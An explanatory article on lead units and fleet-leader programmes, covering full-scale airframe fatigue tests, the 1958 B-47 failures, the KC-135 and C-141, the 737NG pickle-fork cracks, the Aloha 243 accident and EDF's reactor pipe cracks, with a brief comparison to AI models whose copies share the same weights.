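# Lead units and fleet-leader programs: finding shared defects in a few units before they spread

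## What is a lead unit, and why can it warn the rest?

A lead unit is a machine, component or whole plant that engineers run, test or inspect ahead of others of the same design, so that they can find shared flaws in it first. Airlines, air forces, engine makers, nuclear utilities and navies use this method. Software companies do something similar when they release a new program to a small group of users first, and AI companies now do so with new models.

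Suppose that 100 identical machines each contain a steel bracket with too sharp a corner. A crack starts at the corner, and the bracket breaks after 10,000 hours of running. The owners don't know about the flaw and run every machine for 1,000 hours a year, so all 100 brackets break at about the same time, at the end of the tenth year. Now suppose that the manufacturer runs two of the machines for 3,000 hours a year instead. Their brackets break after three years and four months. By then the other 98 machines have run for about 3,330 hours, and their owners have six years and eight months left to fit a better bracket. The crews of the first two machines still bear the risk, unless an inspector sees the crack before the bracket breaks.

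Exposure is the use that brings a defect out. In this example, the measure of exposure is running hours. For an airframe it is often better to count flights, for nuclear fuel burnup (the energy released per unit mass of fuel), and for an AI model conversations. The lead margin is how much more exposure the lead unit has than the rest, here about 6,670 hours, or six years and eight months at the owners' rate of use. The bracket has a slow-onset defect, which does harm only after long use.

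### Generic and one-off defects

The two machines could give a warning only because all 100 had the same corner. A flaw shared by every unit of a design or production batch is called a generic defect. Running machines 1 and 2 can't reveal a one-off defect, which is present in only one other unit. If machine 57 also left the factory with a bad weld, somebody has to inspect machine 57 to find it.

ASNR, the French nuclear safety regulator, counts a flaw in design, manufacturing or maintenance as generic if it applies to all reactors. For example, a wrong instruction in a maintenance manual can damage a whole fleet of machines, even if they are well designed.

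When a lead unit cracks, its engineers have to find the cause and then work out whether other units share it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has made this second question a legal test. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the agency issues a binding order when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and judges it "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The word "develop" covers slow-onset defects, so an aircraft with no cracks on the day of the order can still fall under it.

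### How failures depend on age

Whether running ahead helps depends on how the risk of failure changes as a unit gets older. Engineers measure that risk by the failure rate, the share of surviving units that fail in the next short interval of use. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, describes the usual curve as a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls for some weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and climbs again as materials wear out. One formula, the Weibull distribution, can represent each of these periods. It gives the fraction of units that have failed by age t as

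F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

where α sets the time scale and β the shape. With β below 1 the failure rate falls with age, with β equal to 1 it is constant, and with β above 1 it rises.

Early failures mostly come from defects specific to one unit. Typical causes are poor workmanship and weak quality control, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*. A lead unit's survival through its first months is therefore little evidence about the welds in other units, unless a whole batch went through the same bad process. The usual remedy for early failures is to run every unit for a while before delivery.

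A new design has early troubles too, and units built to that design share them. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman counted perhaps 16 serious failures of the Space Shuttle's main engines in about 250,000 seconds of operation. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, as engineers found and fixed faults. The first units of a design can reveal such faults while there are still few others to repair.

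A lead unit gives much less warning of failures that occur at a constant rate. A typical cause is a chance load greater than the part can bear, and a machine that has run 10,000 hours is no more likely to meet one in the next hour than a new machine is. In the invented fleet, the two lead machines run 6,000 of the fleet's 104,000 hours a year, so about 16 in every 17 of these failures would happen among the other 98 machines. The two could be expected to show the weakness first only if they ran long enough before the others started.

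Running ahead works best for wear-out, since the lead unit reaches the dangerous age while the rest are still young. But units do not all wear out at the same age. NIST gives the example of fuel pumps with β = 1.5 and α = 8,000 hours, the age by which 63 percent have failed. In cars that use the pumps for 800 hours a year, about 30 percent fail within five years, which is half that age. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) reports a test of 30 identical ball bearings whose lives differed so widely that NASA ruled out replacing them at any fixed age. If the weakest bracket among the 98 machines lasts only 5,000 hours, the owners have 20 months to act after the lead brackets break, a quarter of the time they expected.

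The same guide compares three studies of how equipment fails, from United Airlines in 1968, Sweden in 1973 and the US Navy in 1982. Age-related patterns accounted for only 8 to 23 percent of the total, which is awkward for the lead-unit method. Complex equipment has many parts that fail for different reasons at different ages, and most of it has no marked wear-out age. Simple parts under repeated load or steady wear do have one, and NASA lists tires, brake pads, compressor blades and structural members as examples. This minority includes airframes and engine blades, two of the main uses of lead units.

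### What a shared design spreads

The French utility EDF operates a fleet of reactors that are technically very similar. ASNR points out that this gives the operator and regulator long experience of each type, but also raises the risk that one flaw affects every reactor. EDF encountered this problem when it discovered stress corrosion cracks in piping connected to the primary cooling system. These cracks form where metal is under tension in a corrosive environment. Several reactors had to shut down at the same time. EDF's inspections have so far found more than 80 significant cracks, some of which put the strength of the pipes in doubt, though ASNR now considers the situation under control.

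Similar reactors can share a flaw that stops them all, but their similarity also helps inspectors find it. When a weld cracks in one reactor, welds with the same shape and position in the others are obvious places to look. EDF identified the welds most sensitive to this kind of cracking and ranked its inspections and repairs accordingly, a strategy that ASN, ASNR's predecessor, judged appropriate. Routine safety reviews also use these similarities. According to ASN, EDF first examines what all reactors of a type have in common, then applies the results to each reactor at its own review. This avoids much repetition for the 32 reactors of 900 megawatts, but ASN reminded EDF that the Bugey reactors, which have an older design, need their own review process.

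Software is the extreme case of standardization because every copy of a version has the same contents. The same is true of an AI model. A company trains it once, and copies of the same numerical weights answer all of its users, so every copy shares any flaw in the weights. ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that relays Bloomberg. Several model versions share that traffic, but a version that served only 1% of users would still reach 12 million people a week. Some of them will encounter flaws, since no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Weights do not wear out as metal does, so a slow-onset defect in a model is more likely to be a gradual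 effect on the people who use it.

### The forms a lead unit takes

Aircraft makers test a complete airframe, or a large part of one, in a laboratory rig that repeatedly applies the loads of flight. This fatigue test article never flies. Since the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), US rules have required evidence from such full-scale tests that widespread cracking will not occur within the airplane's intended service life. In service, the aircraft or engine with the most accumulated use is called the fleet leader, or high-time unit. It becomes the leader through ordinary operation, so nobody has to build it or set it aside for testing.

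An operator can also turn chosen units into lead units by using them harder than the rest. *Lead-the-Fleet* (Gorak and Kwinn, 2004) analyses a US Army program that did this with helicopters. Test pilots flew selected aircraft more often and through more severe manoeuvres than ordinary crews do, to expose faults before they appeared in the field. The Army's first program, from 1986 to 1995, led to 11 modification orders, 13 engineering change proposals and 11 other changes to maintenance, and saved about $100 million.

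Nuclear engineers more often test a new part in an existing plant. A lead test assembly is a bundle of fuel rods with features that the regulator has not yet approved for unrestricted use. A utility loads a few of these assemblies into a working reactor alongside ordinary fuel. When a plant's whole design is new, the first plant built serves as the lead unit for later ones, whether or not its owners intended it. Navies have built prototype submarine reactors on land, where engineers can run them and take them apart more easily than at sea. In software, the lead unit is an early group of users who receive a new version while the company watches for problems and decides whether to release it more widely.

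### Four conditions for a useful warning

A program needs enough lead units, because a few may not represent the rest of the fleet. Feynman described an early certification rule for the Shuttle's engines under which two sample engines, naturally the fleet leaders, each had to run without failure for twice the time that engineers wanted to certify. He objected that those two might be exceptions if several other engines failed after a short time. Turbine-blade cracking did vary between inspections, with three cracked blades found after 1,900 seconds of running in one case and none after 4,200 in another. Adding units that don't fail improves an estimate slowly, because its precision depends on the number of failures. NIST notes that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. The number of lead units required for a given defect can be calculated,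 and it can be uncomfortably large.

Lead units must also resemble the rest of the fleet in both how they are made and how they are used. When the Army asked Gorak and Kwinn's centre to relate data from a revived Lead-the-Fleet program to the rest of its helicopters, the analysts found that the lead data were unique and did not correlate with the fleet's. Hard use almost inevitably creates this problem, because the conditions that put a lead unit ahead also make it different. According to NIST, acceleration is valid only if higher stress produces the same failures as normal use, but sooner, and each kind of failure speeds up by a different amount. NIST calculates that raising the temperature from 25 to 125 °C speeds up one chemical process 133 times and another 17,597 times, because they need different amounts of energy to start. A month at 125 °C may therefore age a part by the equivalent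 of about 11 years at 25 °C for one defect and more than a thousand years for another.

A lead unit has to be far enough ahead to cover the variation between units and leave time to find a defect's cause, design a repair and fit it everywhere. US law sets a minimum lead for airliners. Under the fatigue rule, in the text that LegalFix reproduces, the FAA may certify an airplane before its full-scale fatigue test is complete, but until then no airplane may exceed half the cycles that the test article has reached. If the test article has completed 20,000 simulated flights, no airplane in service may exceed 10,000. The lead also has to be in the kind of exposure that causes the defect. If two machines run three times as many hours as the others but all of them stand in the same sea air, those two are well ahead in fatigue but hardly ahead in rust.

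Finally, someone must inspect the lead units and be able to act on what they find. ASN concluded from the French cracks that EDF must check better in places where nobody expects deterioration. But inspection doesn't help if the people in charge explain the findings away. After earlier Shuttle flights, engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the solid rocket boosters. Officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next would be safe. They also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all.

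Under the rules set out in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* guidance, civil aircraft manufacturers must report defects, develop a design change that corrects the unsafe condition, and build it into future production. Owners must comply with the orders that apply to their aircraft. The Army's program had no such requirements to protect it. It lost its funding in 1995, after what Gorak and Kwinn call a largely successful run, and its successor first flew in May 2002.

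## What does a fatigue test of a whole airframe find before the fleet does?

Metal fatigue can break a part under a load it has safely carried thousands of times. In flight, lift bends an aircraft's wings upward and cabin pressure stretches its fuselage, and after landing both relax. Where stress concentrates, usually at a fastener hole, a joint or the corner of a window, this repeated loading starts a tiny crack. Later loads gradually lengthen the crack until the remaining metal can't carry the next large load and the part snaps. If the cause lies in the design, every aircraft of the type has the same stress concentration, so they all share a defect that develops slowly.

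For about 50 years after the Wright brothers, aircraft makers relied mainly on static tests, loading an airframe beyond the greatest load they expected in service (the design limit load). The US Air Force's B-47 bomber passed such a test at 150 percent of that load. *The History of the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program* (Negaard, 1980) points out that passing gave no assurance that the aircraft would survive smaller loads repeated many times.

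### From flight loads to a teardown

For a full-scale fatigue test, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) recommends using a production airframe, or a portion of one, with the same materials, joints, coatings and order of assembly as the aircraft that airlines will fly. The agency considers a complete airframe probably the most practical choice for a new airliner because so many areas can crack.

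Engineers then combine measured loads from gusts, manoeuvres, landings, taxiing and pressurization with an expected pattern of flights. The resulting load sequence typically represents a tenth of the service life, and the rig repeats it until the test ends. To save time, engineers leave out small loads that do no damage. They also trim the rarest and largest loads, which can bias the result. *Some Observations to Recent Full Scale Fatigue Tests* (Yiu, Bulmer and Webb, 2023) describes how the manufacturer GKN Aerospace checks such shortcuts. Its engineers pick control points where fatigue is most likely or where the main loads enter the structure, and calculate the damage at each point under the full and shortened sequences. They accept the shortened sequence only if the two results agree within a set tolerance.

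Hydraulic jacks apply the loads, and for a pressurized fuselage the rig also raises and releases the cabin pressure. In a B-47 test that began in 1958 at Langley, Virginia, six jacks loaded the wings and one loaded the fuselage. Huston reports in *Results of a Cyclic Load Test of an RB-47E Airplane* that the jacks simulated small gusts at four a minute, large gusts at two a minute, and the change from ground to air and back at one a minute. The rig ran continuously except during maintenance, repairs and inspection.

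The Langley crew inspected the aircraft after every two blocks of loads. They pulled 71 bolts from each outer wing splice and 50 from each inner one, and looked into the holes with a borescope. Even in a laboratory, some cracks were hard to find. Twenty cracks in the leading edge of the wing were easy to see under load, but nearly all of them were practically invisible without it. One night someone noticed other small cracks only because they disturbed the reflection of an overhead light bulb.

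Engineers can track how fast a crack grew by adding marker loads, which are distinctive loads at known points in the test sequence. Each one leaves a band on the crack surface. After the test, engineers can open the crack and match the bands to the load record to work out how long the crack was at each point.

After the last cycle, the manufacturer has to show how much strength the airframe has left. It can load the airframe to the level that regulations require a damaged structure to bear. If the airframe holds, it is strong enough, but the test doesn't measure its hidden cracks. A teardown does, but it destroys the airframe. Technicians remove the fasteners, take the structure apart and examine every area where many cracks could form together. Engineers use the results to decide which parts to redesign for future production, which to replace on existing aircraft, and when airlines should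 start inspecting the others.

GKN recently followed much of this procedure on two components instead of a whole airframe, testing a flap and a flaperon for an aircraft labelled F6X. (A flaperon is a hinged surface on the rear edge of a wing that serves as both flap and aileron.) Some of the flap's upper skin panels buckled early in the test, an effect that fatigue calculations normally leave out. Yet after two design lifetimes of loading, inspectors found no natural cracks in the structure GKN had designed. They then made a 2-millimetre saw cut at a critical point and compared its growth with their predictions.

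After 50,000 simulated flights, GKN inspected the flaperon and found a crack that had formed on its own at a rounded corner of a lever arm. It measured 5 by 3 millimetres. The engineers let it grow for another 10,000 flights and then applied the limit load, after which it was about 9 millimetres long. GKN proposed that airline inspections should be able to detect a 2-millimetre crack. With growth this slow, inspectors would have thousands of flights to find one.

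### The B-47 losses of 1958

The B-47 made up the largest part of the US nuclear bomber force, and three manufacturers had built 2,041 of them. The Air Force planned to keep the type until 1965 but had never specified a service life in flight hours. The aircraft's maximum weight had grown from 125,000 pounds in the prototype to 206,700 in the B-47E. In the second half of 1957, crews began to fly this high-altitude bomber extensively at low level, where turbulence is stronger, and to practise abrupt climbs for releasing nuclear weapons. Laboratory scientists knew that the added weight and the new kind of flying would shorten the aircraft's life, but could not say whether the danger began at 500 hours or 2,000.

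Five aircraft broke up within five weeks. Negaard gives their flight hours and attributes every loss except that of 21 March to fatigue.

| Date in 1958 | Place | Completed flight hours | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Near Homestead, Florida | 2,077 | Centre wing section failed three minutes after takeoff |
| 13 March | Tulsa, Oklahoma | 2,418 | Lower skin of the left wing failed |
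| 21 March | Near Avon Park, Florida | 1,129 | Pilot overstressed the aircraft in a pull-up |
| 10 April | Near Langford, New York | 1,265 | Fuselage failed before a refuelling rendezvous |
| 15 April | Near McDill Air Force Base, Florida | 1,419 | Aircraft broke up in a storm shortly after takeoff |

Two of the four fatigue losses involved aircraft with fewer than 1,500 hours, so watching only the most-flown bombers would not have protected the fleet. The Air Force banned low flying and restricted speed, weight and turns while mechanics checked the aircraft. Its first inspection order, on 16 April, covered three places on the wing. It withdrew the order six days later, after investigators traced the 10 April crash to a fourth place, on the fuselage. An emergency program then reworked 1,622 aircraft for $62 million, but nobody knew how long the repairs would last or where the next crack would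 appear.

The Air Force arranged for three laboratories to load B-47s until they broke. Boeing ran one test in Wichita, Douglas ran another in Tulsa, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, began the third at Langley. The engineers considered the wing the critical part. On 8 August, after 1,275 simulated flight hours, Boeing's test aircraft broke in the fuselage instead. Both upper longerons, the beams that run lengthwise along the fuselage, failed at station 508, a numbered position along its length. Including its earlier flying, the aircraft had reached only 3,442 hours in total.

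In September, crack-detecting wires revealed the same damage in the Douglas aircraft at 3,022 hours, before the longerons could fail completely. By then, the laboratory tests were barely ahead of the fleet. On 16 September, cracked longerons were also found in a B-47 in service with 2,900 flight hours. Boeing had meanwhile designed a reinforcement, and Huston's strain gauges at Langley showed that it reduced the highest stress in that area by 34 percent.

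The three laboratories built their rigs from the same drawings and followed the same specified loads, but their results differed considerably. Boeing's wing failed near the fuselage after a total of 5,872 flown and simulated hours. Langley stopped its test at 5,818 hours, when a 21-inch crack opened in the lower skin of the right wing. Douglas kept its aircraft going to about 10,000 hours by drilling holes at the tips of cracks to stop them spreading. The right wing then failed less than four inches from where Langley's had.

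Some of the difference came from the aircraft. Boeing's had flown nearly 2,200 hours before its test and Langley's only 918, and they were reinforced at different stages. Still, any one of these tests would have been an unreliable basis for predicting the fleet's life. They were better at showing which parts needed modification, and Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, judges that they served that purpose. By November 1958, Air Force engineers felt certain of 3,000 hours of service and hoped for 5,000.

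### The Aircraft Structural Integrity Program

In April 1958, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, asked what the crisis implied for other aircraft. He thought it essential to "learn what we bought in terms of service life". Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, informally approved the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program on 12 June and made it official in November. The program was meant to control fatigue in existing fleets, predict how long aircraft would last, and give designers better ways to avoid fatigue.

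A new design now had to pass a laboratory test that simulated its expected use. The Air Force divided the test life by a scatter factor, usually four, so a fighter meant to fly 4,000 hours had to survive 16,000 on the rig. Results varied widely, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of an engineering handbook. In the F-105D, a frame that carried the wing loads failed before 20 percent of one lifetime. Engineers fitted a modified frame and greatly reduced the test loads, but the new frame lasted only 116 percent of a lifetime. The F-104G completed all four lifetimes without major cracking.

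The program also began to regulate when tests take place. Lockheed tested the C-5A transport in 1971, too late to change any of the 81 aircraft in production, and its wings appeared to be cracking extensively after less than a third of a design lifetime. The National Research Council's *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997) recounts that the Air Force responded by requiring one full lifetime of testing before it authorized full production of future aircraft.

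### How marker loads misled the KC-135 test

In 1962 the Air Force decided to test the KC-135, an aerial refueling tanker. The wing failed after 55,000 simulated hours, and a teardown revealed several hundred smaller cracks. Engineers put the wing's safe life at about 13,000 hours. But by the late 1960s, wings in service were cracking earlier than expected.

The marker loads were part of the explanation. Every 200 flights, the rig had pulled the wing to 90 percent of its limit load to leave bands on the crack surfaces that would help engineers measure the wing's life. A heavy pull can permanently stretch the metal at the tip of a crack, which slows the crack's growth under the smaller loads that follow. The marker loads had therefore lengthened the wing's life in the test. In a second test in 1972, engineers left them out, and the wing cracked more and failed at 43,200 hours.

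The fleet was also closer to danger than this lower figure suggested. Boeing took apart six wings from aircraft in service, and an expert panel concluded in 1977 that widespread fatigue damage was setting in between 8,000 and 9,000 flight hours. Dividing the test figure of 43,200 hours by the usual factor of four would have given 10,800. The test figure was the time at which a whole wing broke, while the panel was concerned with the earlier stage at which many small cracks remove a wing's reserve of strength.

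Inspection alone was a poor defence, because a crack could reach critical size while still hidden under the head of a fastener. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) describes a KC-135 whose lower wing panel failed over a length of 28 inches in 1971. On the advisory panel's recommendation, the Air Force restricted aircraft that had reached 8,500 hours and replaced the centre and inner lower wing surfaces with a different aluminium alloy, which Boeing had used on the 707. It kept the original alloy in the outer wing and treated the fastener holes to resist cracking.

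### How long an airliner may fly

Widespread fatigue damage means a structure has cracks in many places at once, large enough and close enough together to reduce its strength below the required level. The cracks may lie along one row of rivets or in several neighbouring frames. Designers often provide more than one path for a load, so that when one part breaks, the parts beside it can carry its load. That protection disappears if those parts are cracked too. At first, the cracks are typically too small for normal inspections to detect reliably.

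In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made 89,680 flights lost an 18-foot section of its upper cabin in the air. *Crackdown on Fatigue* (Werfelman, 2011) traces the US campaign against widespread fatigue damage to this accident. Some operators later argued that safety did not justify a further rule, because no major US accident had been attributed to such damage since then. The FAA disagreed, pointing out that workers had found many cases by chance, for example while stripping paint, and that a growing number of airliners had outlived their original design goals.

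The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) requires manufacturers to set a limit of validity for new airliner designs and certain existing airliners. The limit is a number of flights, flight hours or both, and test evidence and analysis must show that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely before an airliner reaches it. An airliner that reaches the limit must stop flying unless the FAA has approved an extension, which typically requires more full-scale test evidence. For the Airbus A319, the FAA set a default of 48,000 flights or 60,000 flight hours.

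The regulations don't prescribe how high the limit must be, but a higher one needs a longer test. Under the FAA guidance, engineers treat the life of a single test article as the fleet's average and then allow for aircraft that crack sooner. If a test airframe completes 90,000 simulated flights and still has the required strength, the manufacturer can set the limit at 30,000 flights, a third of the test, without ordering any work to prevent widespread cracking. For a limit of 45,000, it may have to require inspections from 30,000 flights onward. Where inspectors can't find the cracks reliably, owners have to modify or replace the affected structure at 30,000.

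Until the test is finished, aircraft in service are instead limited to half the cycles the test article has completed, and this limit rises as the test proceeds. At certification, the manufacturer should already have evidence for at least one year of safe operation, which means at least 4,000 test cycles for an aircraft that makes 2,000 flights a year.

### Corrosion, repairs and changed use

A test rig can compress decades of flights into a much shorter time, but not decades of exposure to damp and salt. In 1991 the Air Force took apart a retired KC-135 to learn where hidden corrosion develops. The aircraft had spent 29 years in the very corrosive environment at Mildenhall, England. Engineers worried that corrosion would cause early fatigue cracks. Fuselage panels from heavily used 707s were mildly reassuring, since they were badly corroded but showed no sign that corrosion had caused early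 fatigue cracking. But the 707 and KC-135 differ in construction, so an expert review in 1996 asked for more inspections and analysis. For civil aircraft, the FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) lists a separate program of mandatory corrosion inspections.

Repairs also make each aircraft in service different from the one on the rig. Airlines have to assess certain repairs under another FAA program, and a new major repair may need its own analysis or test. Repairs can change the test article too, and Boeing ended its B-47 test partly because the wing had so many splices and patches that it no longer resembled a normal B-47 wing. The rig can also cause damage that would not occur in flight. Huston believed that some of the cracks near the front of the Langley aircraft came from the way the landing gear held it to the floor.

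A test also becomes less relevant when crews change how they fly. The Air Force's training command dramatically changed its use of the T-38 jet without telling the maintenance engineers, who left the inspection intervals as they were. Lincoln links this to a structural failure. The usual remedy is to record the loads on aircraft in service. In 1958 the Air Force set aside $150,000 for recorders on six B-47s and six B-52s. Engineers can use such records to convert each aircraft's flying into equivalent hours of a standard pattern of use.

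They did this for the C-141 transport and estimated that widespread damage in the long joints of its wings would begin at about 45,000 equivalent hours. Inspectors then found more cracks in aircraft in service, and the manufacturer lowered the figure to 37,000. A C-141 could keep flying beyond that age without new lower wing surfaces only if inspectors checked more than 6,000 fastener holes every 120 days.

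## What do inspections of the oldest aircraft reveal?

Aircraft of one type enter service over many years, so they are never all the same age. If an airline receives one new aircraft a month for five years and flies each 2,000 times a year, the first will always be nearly 10,000 flights ahead of the sixtieth. By closely inspecting the first few, called fleet leaders, the airline can learn what to expect in the others, including the effects of weather, repairs and rough handling that a laboratory test leaves out. The drawback is that fleet leaders carry passengers while they accumulate those extra flights.

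### Age exploration

In 1974 the US Department of Defense commissioned United Airlines to report on how airlines plan economical maintenance. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap published the result in 1978 as *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. According to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, this work and the studies that NASA compared both found that most aircraft parts outside the structure do not fail mainly from age. Looking for early signs of failure in such parts is better than overhauling them on a fixed schedule.

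Structural fatigue and corrosion get worse with age, but when an aircraft type is new, nobody knows how soon they will appear. Finding out is called age exploration, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *JAP(D) 100C-22* (2012) defines as "the process of determining age-reliability relationships".

In the invented fleet, engineers might begin cautiously by opening up the five oldest aircraft when each reaches 12,000 flights. If they find a cracked fitting in the first, the youngest aircraft is still almost 10,000 flights short of that age. If all five are sound, the engineers can postpone the first inspection of the others to 15,000 flights, as long as they inspect the leaders again at that age. Each clean result supports only a limited extension, and only for the parts they inspected.

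### The 737NG pickle fork

In 2019, workers converting passenger Boeing 737NGs into cargo aircraft found cracks in the pickle fork, a part named for its shape that helps hold the wings to the fuselage. Boeing had built the 737NG family since the 1990s. It had designed the part for 90,000 flights, but operators were finding cracks at 35,000, according to AVweb's *More Cracks Found In Boeing 737NG "Pickle Forks"*. The converted aircraft served as lead units by accident, since the workers had opened them for another purpose.

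The FAA's first order took effect on 3 October 2019. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021) restates its deadlines, which depended on how many flights an aircraft had made. Airlines had seven days to inspect any aircraft with at least 30,000 flights. They generally had another 1,000 flights to inspect those with between 22,600 and 30,000, and most aircraft with fewer flights could wait until they reached 22,600. Airlines had to repair cracked aircraft before they flew again and reinspect uncracked ones within 3,500 flights.

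The Associated Press' *Cracks were found in a key structural part on 38 Boeing jets* reported that airlines worldwide had inspected 810 aircraft by the end of the first week and found that 38, or 5 percent, needed repairs. The Brazilian airline Gol grounded 11 aircraft. Southwest found cracks in only 2 of the 200 it had inspected, or 1 percent, according to DW. Southwest could easily have underestimated the problem if nobody had pooled the results. The FAA required airlines to report clean inspections as well as cracks, so engineers could calculate the share of aircraft affected.

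Airlines soon found cracks in younger aircraft too. Qantas found a cracked aircraft with just under 27,000 flights, and Southwest found one with 28,500. An inspection order limited to aircraft with more than 30,000 flights would not have covered either.

The reports and laboratory examination of removed fittings led the FAA to tighten its inspection schedule in 2021. It decided that the first inspection came too late for the 737-900ER and that the interval between inspections was too long for all versions. Some airlines asked for 30 days to report their findings because Boeing already had a year of data. The FAA allowed ten days because it and Boeing still needed the results to understand the cracking and develop a permanent fix.

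Further reports of cracks led to another order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), which added ultrasonic inspections. The estimated labour for each aircraft rose from one hour to four, and the cost of one round of inspections for the 1,911 affected US aircraft rose from $162,435 to $649,740. Sun Country Airlines worried about false alarms and asked to recheck certain suspected cracks at short intervals instead of replacing the part immediately. The FAA refused because it had no data showing that flying with such a crack was safe.

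### Supplemental inspections for older airliners

In 1978 the FAA added damage tolerance to its design rules for airliners. Under this approach, engineers assume the structure contains a crack and calculate how many flights the crack would take to grow from a detectable length to a dangerous one. They set the inspection interval so that inspectors have more than one chance to find it. If growth takes 8,000 flights, for example, inspections every 4,000 flights give them two chances.

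Airliners certified before 1978 had not gone through this analysis, so they needed supplemental structural inspection programs. The program for the 737 was due to take effect by November 1985. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains that it covered only structure that needed a new, directed inspection. It left out places where engineers expected damage to be obvious, including the thin fuselage skin. They believed that if the skin cracked, reinforcing straps would stop the tear and a flap of skin would open, releasing the cabin pressure safely. Several tests and the fleet's record seemed to support this.

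### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737-200 flying from Hilo to Honolulu lost the cabin roof behind its front door as it reached 24,000 feet. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, and she died. Eight other people were seriously injured, and the captain landed on Maui. The aircraft was a fleet leader, with 89,680 flights, among the most of any 737 in the world.

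The roof separated at a lap joint, where the edge of one skin panel overlaps the next by about three inches. On the first 291 aircraft, the joint had both glue and three rows of rivets, and the glue was meant to carry the pressure load. The glue had to stay at dry-ice temperature until shortly before use, and moisture, poor surface preparation or early hardening could spoil the bond. Some areas never bonded, and others separated as water got in and corroded the metal. The rivets then had to carry the load, and their holes had sharp edges where cracks could start. All 291 aircraft shared the vulnerable design, but bond quality varied at random from place to place.

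The same FAA account records 18 years of warnings. The joints take their numbers from the stringers, the lengthwise stiffeners of the fuselage.

| Year | What operators found | What Boeing and the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Corrosion in lap joints | Boeing advised sealing the joints, which helped only partly |
| 1972 | | Boeing introduced a thicker joint on new aircraft and advised corrosion inspections on existing ones |
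| 1974 | Reinforcing straps coming unglued | Boeing advised looking for fatigue cracks, though nobody had yet seen any in service |
| 1987 | Fatigue cracks at stringers 4, 10 and 14 | Boeing issued an alert covering six pairs of joints, but the FAA ordered inspections only at stringer 4 |

The aircraft failed at stringer 10 on the left side. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had chosen stringer 4 because statistics suggested it was more likely to crack, and because inspecting every joint would have taken a lot of work. Starting there was reasonable, but the order did not require airlines to inspect the other joints afterward.

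Aloha had further reasons to inspect its 737s. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described them in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA that drew on its accident report, NTSB/AAR-89/03. Aloha's 737s accumulated flights faster than any other operator's and flew in a harsh, corrosive environment, and the airline had already found a 7.5-inch crack at stringer 10 on another of its aircraft.

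Aloha's maintenance schedule hid the danger because it counted flight hours rather than flights. Aloha completed a major inspection every 15,000 flight hours, which looked stricter than Boeing's recommended 20,000. But its aircraft made about 2.5 flights an hour, roughly twice the rate Boeing had assumed, so Aloha's interval was about 38,000 flights, against 25,000 under Boeing's plan. Aloha also divided the inspection into 52 packages spread over eight years, and its staff did much of the work overnight, so they never had the whole aircraft open at once to judge its general condition.

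Inspection failed even where the FAA had ordered it. In November 1987, Aloha's inspectors found cracks at stringer 4 on the right side of the accident aircraft, and mechanics made two repairs. After the accident, investigators found more cracks between those repairs, some visible to the naked eye. Many others were large enough to find with an eddy-current probe, which detects cracks by how they disturb an electric current in the metal. Aloha's staff said they had used one, but the maintenance records contain no entry for it.

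A second letter, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the Air Transport Association, an airline group, describes the work. Inspectors had to examine about 1,300 rivets closely, often at night, while moving along scaffolding with a bright light. Sometimes they needed ropes tied to the hangar rafters to keep from falling. The NTSB reasoned that people who see one sound rivet after another naturally begin to expect no cracks. The inspector who found the stringer 4 cracks and the colleague who first trained him had each received two hours of formal training in such inspection methods.

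Boeing had evaluated Aloha's maintenance and noted the "deteriorated condition of the high cycle 737s in the fleet", but it preferred to discuss its findings only with the airline, and the FAA's inspector was denied access to them. After the accident, almost every 737 at Aloha showed bulging skin, popped rivets or flaking paint along its lap joints. Aloha scrapped two of them along with the accident aircraft. The NTSB concluded that pilots and mechanics had come to accept the classic signs of corrosion as normal.

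Other airlines' aircraft had the same damage at an earlier stage. *Concern grows over inspections of aging planes* (Garfinkel, 1989) reported that inspectors later found tiny cracks on half of the 737 fleet. Within days of the accident, the FAA ordered inspections and limited the altitude of older 737s, which reduces the pressure on the fuselage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Order Curbs Use of Older 737s*, American Airlines had to inspect 16 aircraft used on short flights. A repair program based on the warnings of the 1970s could have started more than a decade earlier.

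### What the aging-aircraft rules changed

The NTSB mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance program. In its summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, it also criticized the FAA for leaving out the other joints, and both Boeing and the FAA for never arranging a permanent repair.

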